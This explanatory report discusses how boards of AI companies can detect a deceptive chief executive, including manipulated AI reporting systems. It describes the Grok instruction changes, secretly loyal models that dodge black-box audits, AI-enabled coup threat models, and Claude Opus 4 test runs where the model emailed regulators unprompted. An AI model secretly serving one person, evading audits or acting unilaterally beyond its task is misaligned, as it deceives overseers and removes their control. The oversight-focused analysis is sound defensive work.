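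AI systems have one advantage over staff when a board is trying to prove deception. A chief executive can discourage staff from reporting bad news without writing anything down, but an AI system usually needs the instruction in writing. If the company keeps that instruction where the chief executive can't delete it, directors may find better evidence than they would if the chief executive had only dropped a spoken hint to staff.

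### The changes to Grok

The best publicly documented case of people changing an AI system's answers through its instructions is that of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, then called xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*. Early on May 14, somebody changed the instructions again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions.

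xAI called this an unauthorised modification. It already had a review process for such changes, but whoever made this one got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions, add checks and have staff monitor its answers around the clock. It did not explain how an unauthorised person had such extensive access, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out. Nor did it identify the person or disclose how they had changed the model, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

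Users noticed within hours because Grok was giving absurd answers to many people. If someone had made a similar change to a system that writes board papers, the directors might never have known, because a board paper has about ten readers and an omission doesn't look absurd.

Musk has also openly had Grok's answers changed. In July 2025, a user complained that Grok had named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and a day later Grok's answer was low birth rates, The New York Times reported in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). Musk was entitled to change his company's product, but a chief executive could change an internal reporting system just as quickly without telling anyone.

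That month users also found that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said that the model, which could identify xAI as its maker, had looked for what the company or Musk might think. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) apparently refers to this case when it mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views on some politically sensitive questions. If xAI's explanation is right, a model can defer to the chief executive without anyone ordering it to. A board could check for this by having its reporting system summarize the same log twice, once with a memo from the chief executive calling the results excellent and once without it, and comparing the summaries.

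### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is secretly disposed to serve one person's interests over those of the people it appears to serve. Secret loyalties are a central concern of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The paper argues that people who want to seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials or employees, any of whom might refuse, and that highly capable AI could replace these helpers. It warns about systems that openly obey one leader, systems that do so secretly, and leaders who keep the most capable systems to themselves. The head of an AI company is unusually well placed to benefit from all three.

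A reporting system with a secret loyalty to the chief executive could write accurate board papers for years and mislead directors only about the plan that mattered. Its written instructions would look normal, so directors could not detect the loyalty by reading them. If the system also helped to build the company's next models, it might pass the loyalty on to them.

Kwon and colleagues consider the threat serious but addressable. Researchers have already given freely available models simple secret loyalties that outside testers failed to find. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) thought current models lacked the awareness and independence for sophisticated scheming on someone's behalf, but might gain them soon. There is no public evidence so far that any chief executive has tried to use a secretly loyal model.

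The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than harmful goals that arise by accident in training. Nobody is likely to have corrupted every company's models, so one company's model can check another's. Testers also have a short list of suspects, perhaps 25 of them high-priority. Once defenders catch someone, they can shut that person out of the industry.

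A board worried about its own chief executive has only one suspect. But cross-checking is a weaker defence if one company's models become much better than everyone else's, which the essay considers more likely than not. Shutting out the culprit is also harder when the culprit runs the company, because the directors would have to discover the wrongdoing and then act on it themselves.

It is difficult to find out whether a model is secretly loyal to the chief executive. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that questioning a model from the outside mostly failed to reveal a loyalty, even when the testers knew whom it favoured, and that checking the training data worked better. A board therefore has reason to distrust a clean result from testers who could only talk to the model, and to ask whether anyone independent has examined the records of how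 the company trained the model.

A chief executive who only wants to mislead the board probably doesn't need an AI system with a secret loyalty. Editing the system's instructions or withholding a file from it is much easier and involves fewer people. Boards should guard against these simpler methods first, particularly because some of the same measures would also make a secret loyalty harder to create.

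### Safeguards for the board's reports

The most direct safeguard is a reporting system that the board commissions. A committee of outside directors would choose the supplier, pay for the system and write its instructions. The system could read the company's original test logs and access records but not change them. At an AI company, directors will be tempted to use the company's own model, because it is good, cheap and already inside the security perimeter. The chief executive's staff would then control the model even if they could not change its instructions. Engineers who work for the chief executive would also have to connect the system to the records, so the board would need someone to check that nothing is missing.

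A second model from another supplier can provide part of that check. If both models summarise the same log and only one summary includes the nine failures, a director knows where to look. However, most disagreements will be trivial, and two models can share a weakness, such as a tendency to state findings too broadly. Both will also miss whatever the log leaves out. AI companies will be reluctant to send their secrets to a competitor, but the board could run a model with freely available weights on machines that its committee controls. Such a model might be several months behind the best ones, but it could still count failed tests.

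The log needs protection too. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If somebody alters an old entry, the code calculated from it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every code, so the company should automatically send the latest code each day to a person outside the chief executive's control, such as the audit committee's lawyer. Such a log would have helped a board trying to reconstruct who changed a report and when, but it can't reveal a test that nobody recorded. Banerjee and Aarne consider such logging, like the other defences they review, seriously underdeveloped.

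Directors or their auditors can also read a random sample of the raw records. If they read 20 of the 200 safety runs, they have a 73% chance of seeing at least one of the 12 failures. With only one failure, the chance drops to 10%. Sampling is therefore more likely to expose a report that hides a common problem than one that hides a rare event. They would have to read nearly 700 records to have an even chance of finding something that appears in one record in 1,000. Someone outside management should choose the sample, and the people who keep the records should not know in advance which ones will be read.

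Dual approval would require both a manager and someone appointed by the audit committee to consent to any change to the reporting system's instructions, data or model. The software has to enforce this, because a written policy can fail as xAI's review process did. Approvers who receive 40 changes a week will get tired and approve most of them without proper review, so the rule should cover only the systems that produce the board's most important reports.

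| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A system the board commissions | Slanted instructions and selected drafts | Missing data, or a corrupted model if the company supplies it |
| A second supplier's model | Omissions peculiar to one model | Gaps in the log, and weaknesses both models share |
| Tamper-evident logs | Later changes to a record | Anything nobody recorded |
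| Sampling of raw records | Common problems missing from the reports | Rare events |
| Dual approval | Changes by one person acting alone | Two people acting together, or a careless approver |

Using several of these makes sense because they fail in different ways. The board could also test the whole arrangement, much as Soltes tested hotlines. A tester working for the audit committee would add a harmless invented failure to the log, and the committee would check whether it reached the board pack. If it didn't, the directors could check the drafts to see where it was dropped. They would have to remove it from the log before anyone relied on the log to release a model.

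The instructions, drafts and change history are presumably corporate records, so a Delaware director could demand them even at a company with none of these safeguards. The director would have to ask before the company deleted them.

### Should an AI system warn the board about the chief executive?

An AI system that reads the company's messages, test logs and draft papers could notice a deception that no employee sees, and it has no career to lose by reporting it. Whether it should do so depends largely on whether someone with authority has asked it to.

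Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that discourage their models from reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts that Claude might in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission. For now, Anthropic wants Claude to rule this out, because its judgment is not yet good enough and mistakes could do great harm. Claude may still object or refuse to help, and it should never help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's late 2025 Model Spec says its models should not take it upon themselves to enforce laws or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example.

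If a model refuses to falsify a safety summary, the chief executive can try another model, and the directors may never hear about the refusal. The rules that lead one model to refuse may not apply to another. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, senior executives can also get access to versions of a model that lack the usual refusals. A board should ask which rules govern the models used inside the company, and have every refusal in a reporting system recorded where its committee can read it.

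Neither company's rules necessarily prevent a board from asking for warnings. If a committee instructs its own reporting system to alert the chair whenever a board paper contradicts the underlying records, sending those alerts is part of the system's job, as it would be for an internal auditor. The chief executive should know about the instruction but should not be able to remove it.

The main objection to having AI systems warn the board when a chief executive seems to be deceiving it is the risk of false alarms. Suppose one chief executive in 100 is seriously deceiving the board, and a system raises an alarm about 90% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Among 1,000 companies, directors would get nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the alarms would be correct. An honest chief executive could lose the board's trust over a misread joke or a draft that nobody meant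 to send. After several false alarms, directors might ignore a correct one. A rival executive could also plant documents to trigger an alarm, and a model with harmful goals of its own might raise one against a chief executive who was trying to restrain it.

An AI system that reports suspected wrongdoing can overreact. In Anthropic's tests, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), the model sometimes emailed regulators or journalists about wrongdoing invented for the tests when it had access to email and instructions to act boldly. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

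A board can avoid many of these problems by keeping the system's task narrow. Checking whether a paper says "no serious failures" when the log contains nine is much easier than judging whether the chief executive is honest. The alert should go only to the committee's chair and include the conflicting passages, so that a person can check both documents in a few minutes. A wrong alert would then waste little more than those few minutes. Managers might respond by keeping sensitive discussions away from any system the board can search, but the system could still compare what reached the board with what the tests recorded.

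## How could a board recognise a dangerous chief executive in time?

Directors are more likely to see indirect signs, such as a worried employee, two figures that don't agree and an auditor who couldn't open a folder, than a document in which the chief executive sets out a dangerous plan. Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation. How much they should worry directors depends on how often they also occur under honest chief executives and whether they come from separate sources.

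### What two alarms are worth

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of chief executives are dangerous. A board has three sources of information: an internal auditor, private meetings with staff and a regular check of the company's computing records. Each raises an alarm 50% of the time if the chief executive is dangerous and 5% of the time if not.

Out of 10,000 such companies, 200 have a dangerous chief executive. If the channels are independent, at least two of them raise an alarm at 100 of those 200 companies and at about 71 of the other 9,800. So if a board hears at least two alarms, there is a 58% chance that its chief executive is dangerous (100 out of 171).

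If all three channels repeat one executive's account, either all of them raise the alarm or none does. All three raise it at 100 companies with a dangerous chief executive and 490 without one, so the chance that an alarm points to a dangerous chief executive is only 17%, the same as with a single channel. OpenAI's directors may have been closer to this case than they realised, because much of Ilya Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati.

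| What the board hears | Chance that the chief executive is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% |
| A clean board pack written under the chief executive's control | 1.96% |
| No alarm from three independent channels | 0.3% |
| An alarm from exactly one of the three | 5% |
| Alarms from at least two of the three | 58% |
| Alarms from all three | 95% |
| Alarms from all three, repeating one person's account | 17% |

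The figure for the clean pack assumes that 99% of honest chief executives and 97% of dangerous ones send directors a pack with nothing alarming in it, so directors learn almost nothing from receiving one.

Alarms can also go off together for reasons unrelated to danger. Suppose a bitter quarrel over layoffs sets off all three alarms at 2% of the honest companies. The chance that the chief executive is dangerous after two or more alarms then falls from 58% to 27%, even though nobody copied anybody else's story. A board that hears several alarms at once should find out what else was happening at the company.

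The 2% starting figure is made up, and directors may object to it. If it were 0.5%, two or more independent alarms would mean a 26% chance that the chief executive is dangerous. If it were 10%, the chance would be 88%. Directors who disagree about the starting figure can still agree that a second independent source is worth much more than one that repeats the first.

A board that waited for two alarms would miss half of the dangerous chief executives in the example. Acting on a single alarm would catch 175 of the 200 but also flag almost 1,400 honest ones, so the board's response to one alarm should be small and discreet, such as reading a few more records.

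The board also has to find out early enough. If each round of checks has a 20% chance of exposing a hidden plan, monthly rounds have a 74% chance of exposing it within six months, while quarterly rounds have only a 36% chance. An AI company's board could add a round before the company gives a new model access to its internal systems, since a delay in detection could matter most then.

### Checking what the chief executive says

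Directors should not trust their sense of whether someone is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people tried to tell lies from truths. They were right 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Comparing what someone says with evidence works better, especially if the person speaks before seeing the evidence. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, had 82 police trainees question people who had or had not committed a mock theft. Trainees taught to hold back the evidence until the suspect had given an account judged correctly 85% of the time, against 56% for the others. An experienced chief executive is a much harder subject than a student denying a staged theft, but a board can use the same order. Each quarter, directors could choose four factual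 claims, such as "every model our staff use has passed its safety review", ask the chief executive to explain them, and only then produce the original records.

Honest people get facts wrong too, so the pattern of errors matters more than any single one. If a chief executive makes eight errors in a year and at least seven make the company look safer, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided less than 4% of the time. The cause could still be ordinary optimism rather than dishonesty, so directors could compare the chief executive's errors with those of the finance chief and the head of safety, who may be just as optimistic but have less to hide.

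Directors can also put the same question to several people separately. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij and colleagues (2009) interviewed pairs of people who had eaten lunch together or were pretending they had. The pretenders had prepared for the obvious questions. But the interviewers also asked each person to draw the restaurant, and comparing each pair's drawings correctly identified up to 80% of the liars and truth-tellers. A board could ask the heads of safety, security and computing to list, without conferring, every model in use inside the company and who can use it. It should also ask how each of them knows, because matching lists don't independently confirm each other if all three people learned the information from the chief executive at the same meeting.

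Random sampling can find things that nobody thought to mention. Suppose a company runs 5,000 large computing jobs in a quarter, and 50 belong to a hidden project. A random sample of 100 jobs has a 64% chance of including at least one of the 50. If all 50 are among the 1,000 jobs that bypassed normal approval, a sample of 100 from that group has a better than 99% chance. Someone would still have to recognise the job as part of a hidden project. Directors should also check that the list of jobs is complete by comparing it with bills from the electricity supplier or cloud provider. If the listed jobs account for only 90% of the computing the company paid for, someone has to explain the other 10%.

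### Making silence harder to excuse

A board can list in advance a few events that staff must report to the audit committee's chair within two days. At an AI company, these might include an executive overriding a safeguard, a team using a model that skipped its safety review, or a change to how long the company keeps its logs. Each month, the officers in charge would also sign a statement that no listed event had happened beyond those reported. An officer who wanted to hide an event would then have to lie in writing, rather than simply say nothing as managers do in Dye's model.

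Directors should also keep a dated record of what they asked for, what they received and the reason for any refusal. If honest chief executives refuse 10% of reasonable requests and dangerous ones refuse 40%, one refusal raises a 2% chance that the chief executive is dangerous to 7.5%.

Arthur Demoulas, chief executive of the grocery chain Market Basket, told directors that his son or daughter would succeed him, but would not bring either to a board meeting. Two directors correctly inferred from his refusal that neither was ready. The finance chief later agreed, and Demoulas conceded at trial that both were inexperienced, according to Laster.

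All of these methods cost something, and a chief executive who knows about them can adapt.

| Method | What it costs | How a chief executive could adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing statements with records | Perhaps a day's work for each claim, and some embarrassment over trivial errors | Speak vaguely, or let a deputy who believes the false version do the talking |
| Asking people separately | Senior staff's time, and gossip | Coach them, or tell each of them only a harmless part |
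| Random sampling | People who can understand the records | Keep the project out of the records, or disguise it as routine work |
| Events that staff must report | Many trivial reports if the list is too long | Stay just below the thresholds |
| Treating blocked access as evidence | Resentment, especially when a refusal had a good reason | Give directors everything except the one file that matters |

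Boards can respond to some of this adaptation, for instance by asking for important answers in writing and sampling cases just below a threshold. But it could still make their checks much less effective. If adaptation cuts each channel's chance of raising an alarm about a dangerous chief executive from 50% to 20%, at least two of the three channels will raise one for only about 10% of dangerous chief executives. If no channel raises an alarm, the chance that the chief executive is dangerous falls only to 1.2%, instead of 0.3%. A board should therefore tell the chief executive that it makes checks, but not which claims, people or records it will choose next.

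Adapting also has a price for the chief executive, who would need help to coach three department heads or disguise 50 computing jobs.

### A dangerous chief executive or a difficult one?

Demoulas showed many of these warning signs. According to Laster, he refused to give directors his mobile number, told them he did not use email or text messages, and did not want them visiting headquarters. When one director suggested a dinner before each board meeting, Demoulas did not reply. Yet he ran the business well and was open about resisting the board on almost everything.

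A dangerous chief executive has more reason to be selective about what they obstruct. Directors should therefore give less weight to rudeness than to what the chief executive is obstructing, and ask whether the obstruction protects something that would increase the chief executive's personal control.

A secretive chief executive may have a good reason for refusing a request, such as the risk that a competitor will steal a model. The board can test the reason by proposing an arrangement that addresses it. If the worry is leaks, a security-cleared auditor could inspect the files on the company's premises. An honest chief executive should usually accept something like this, perhaps after an argument. If the chief executive raises a new objection to each proposal, the original reason probably wasn't the real one.

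A chief executive who is merely wrong will tend to show directors the evidence they relied on, and to say the same thing in private as in public. One who is deceiving the board may admit only what directors have already proved. These are only tendencies, and a chief executive who is wrong but stubborn can behave much like one who is lying.

Suspicion also changes how directors treat evidence. At a tense meeting in January 2025, Demoulas asked each director whether they would dismiss him. The company secretary, who was also his personal lawyer, had the exchange in her notes but left it out of the draft minutes. One of the outside directors, Jay Hachigian, deleted a conciliatory remark by Demoulas from the draft and wrote that Demoulas had shown no willingness to change. Hachigian agreed that Demoulas had made the remark but thought it gave the wrong impression. Laster called the edit questionable,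 though not a sign of bad faith. A board that is gathering evidence about its chief executive should keep the original notes, including those that help the chief executive.

### Can personality or past behaviour predict misconduct?

Some personality traits are associated with misconduct at work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of many studies. Misconduct had a correlation of 0.43 with narcissism, 0.25 with Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and 0.07 with psychopathy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.43, narcissism would account for less than a fifth of the variation in misconduct, and the studies were mostly of ordinary employees.

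Few chief executives take personality tests for researchers, so studies of top managers use indirect measures. *CFO Narcissism and Financial Reporting Quality* (Ham, Lang and colleagues, 2017) used the size of finance chiefs' signatures as a measure of narcissism, and found that larger signatures went with weaker financial controls and more corrections to published accounts. *Executives' "Off-the-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2015) found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a record of breaking the law, which could include traffic offences, were more likely to commit fraud. Executives who owned luxury goods were not more likely to commit fraud themselves, but other people at the companies they ran were.

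Zhu and Chen found that a narcissistic chief executive's influence over the choice of directors can undermine the board's control of excessive risk-taking (cited in Stevelman and Haan, 2019, *Board Governance for the Twenty-First Century*).

An executive's choice of words is a weak clue too. *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012) analysed what chief executives and finance chiefs said to investors in quarters whose accounts the company later had to correct. Its models for detecting deception beat random guessing by 6% to 16%. Deceptive chief executives used extremely positive words more often and anxious words less often, but executives who know this pattern can learn to avoid it.

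These findings describe differences between groups, so they are weak evidence about any one person. If 2% of chief executives are dangerous, and a trait is twice as common among them as among the rest, a chief executive with that trait has just under a 4% chance of being dangerous. The studies also concern false accounts and ordinary workplace misconduct. Nobody has a sample of chief executives who tried to misuse a powerful AI system, so we don't know which traits would predict it. A board choosing a chief executive would probably learn more by asking directors at the candidate's previous companies whether the candidate had ever misled them.

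### Who would do all this checking?

Part-time directors would struggle to add these checks to their existing work. Shapira and colleagues counted board and committee meetings at the 24 largest S&P 500 companies and found that the average total fell from about 38 in 2015 to about 35 in 2023. When Lockheed Martin gave its governance committee responsibility for environmental and social issues in 2018, the committee still met four times a year, so its older duties presumably got less time. A committee that took on these checks without extra meetings or help would also have less time for its other duties.

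Nili and Kastiel's *Captured Boards* (2017) proposes giving boards their own staff, called a "board suite". According to LexBlog's *How Independent Are Independent Directors* (2017), this would be a full-time counsel who requests information from management, summarises it for directors and assesses whether it is complete. Assessing completeness would help most against a dangerous chief executive. Nili and Kastiel think directors backed by activist investors are only a temporary solution, because most companies never attract such an investor and these directors leave after a few years.

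Stevelman and Haan support the idea and would put the office under the board's authority, perhaps by expanding the company secretary's role. They expect it to be cheap, because most of the information already exists inside the company, and straightforward once the chief executive favours an active board. A dangerous chief executive would not favour one, so the office would need its own right to read records. A secretary who still depended on the chief executive, like the one at Market Basket, would be a poor choice to run it.

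A more ambitious proposal, from *Board 3.0* (Gilson and Gordon, 2019), is to add a few mid-career directors, paid mainly in shares, who would sit on a strategy review committee with its own office of analysts. The paper points out that JPMorgan's revenue grew from $1.8 billion in 1976 to $99.6 billion in 2017, while its board shrank from 24 members to about a dozen. The proposal follows the example of private equity, where an investment firm's senior staff and analysts can spend thousands of hours a year monitoring one company. Term limits would reduce the risk that management wins the new directors over.

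Board 3.0 would give directors much more information about the business, but Gilson and Gordon designed it for judging strategy and left legal compliance to the ordinary directors. A dangerous chief executive might have an excellent strategy, and directors paid in shares might hesitate to pursue a concern that would hurt the share price. An AI company would have to give the analysts a different job, such as checking safety claims and computing records, and pay them in cash.

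Critics doubt that staff alone would change much. In *Board 3.0* (Judge, Brun and colleagues, 2021), a panel discussion of the proposal, the law professor Edward Rock doubted that an outside director with hired consultants would become as effective as an investor with a large stake and a staff of its own. Rock also recounts that in 1972 the former Supreme Court justice Arthur Goldberg agreed to join the board of the airline TWA only if he could hire a staff, and the airline refused.

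Yvonne Hao, a private equity investor who has also run companies, told the panel that she had seen private equity directors demoralise managers by interfering in their work. Gabrielle Sulzberger, a director of several large companies, said that good information comes from a trusting relationship with senior managers. Constant suspicion could damage that relationship and, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts, lead an honest chief executive to share less. In the example with a 2% risk, there are 49 honest chief executives for every dangerous one, so most of this damage would fall on companies with honest chief executives. Checks do less harm if they are routine, cover several executives and rely more on records than on interrogations.

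Money is a smaller obstacle. Five investigators at $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year. Stevelman and Haan note that Disney paid its whole board about $3.5 million in 2017. Working full-time, the investigators would put in about 9,000 hours a year, roughly four times the combined hours of the independent directors on an average S&P 500 board.

A board that relies on its own investigators could become as dependent on them as it was on the chief executive. The investigators would also choose what directors see, and they might exaggerate threats to justify their jobs or side with an executive who wants the top post. Stevelman and Haan see a similar problem in Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson's proposal to let companies hire a firm to serve as their board. Someone would have to oversee that firm, and someone else would have to oversee the overseer, a problem they compare to Russian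 nesting dolls.

A board can't remove this problem, but it can limit the damage. Investigators could serve fixed terms and have no power to give orders to staff. Each year an outside auditor could check a few of their reports, including some that found nothing, against the records. The investigators should also have to show the committee the evidence that favours the chief executive, because a director who sees only the case against someone is again relying on one person's selection of evidence.
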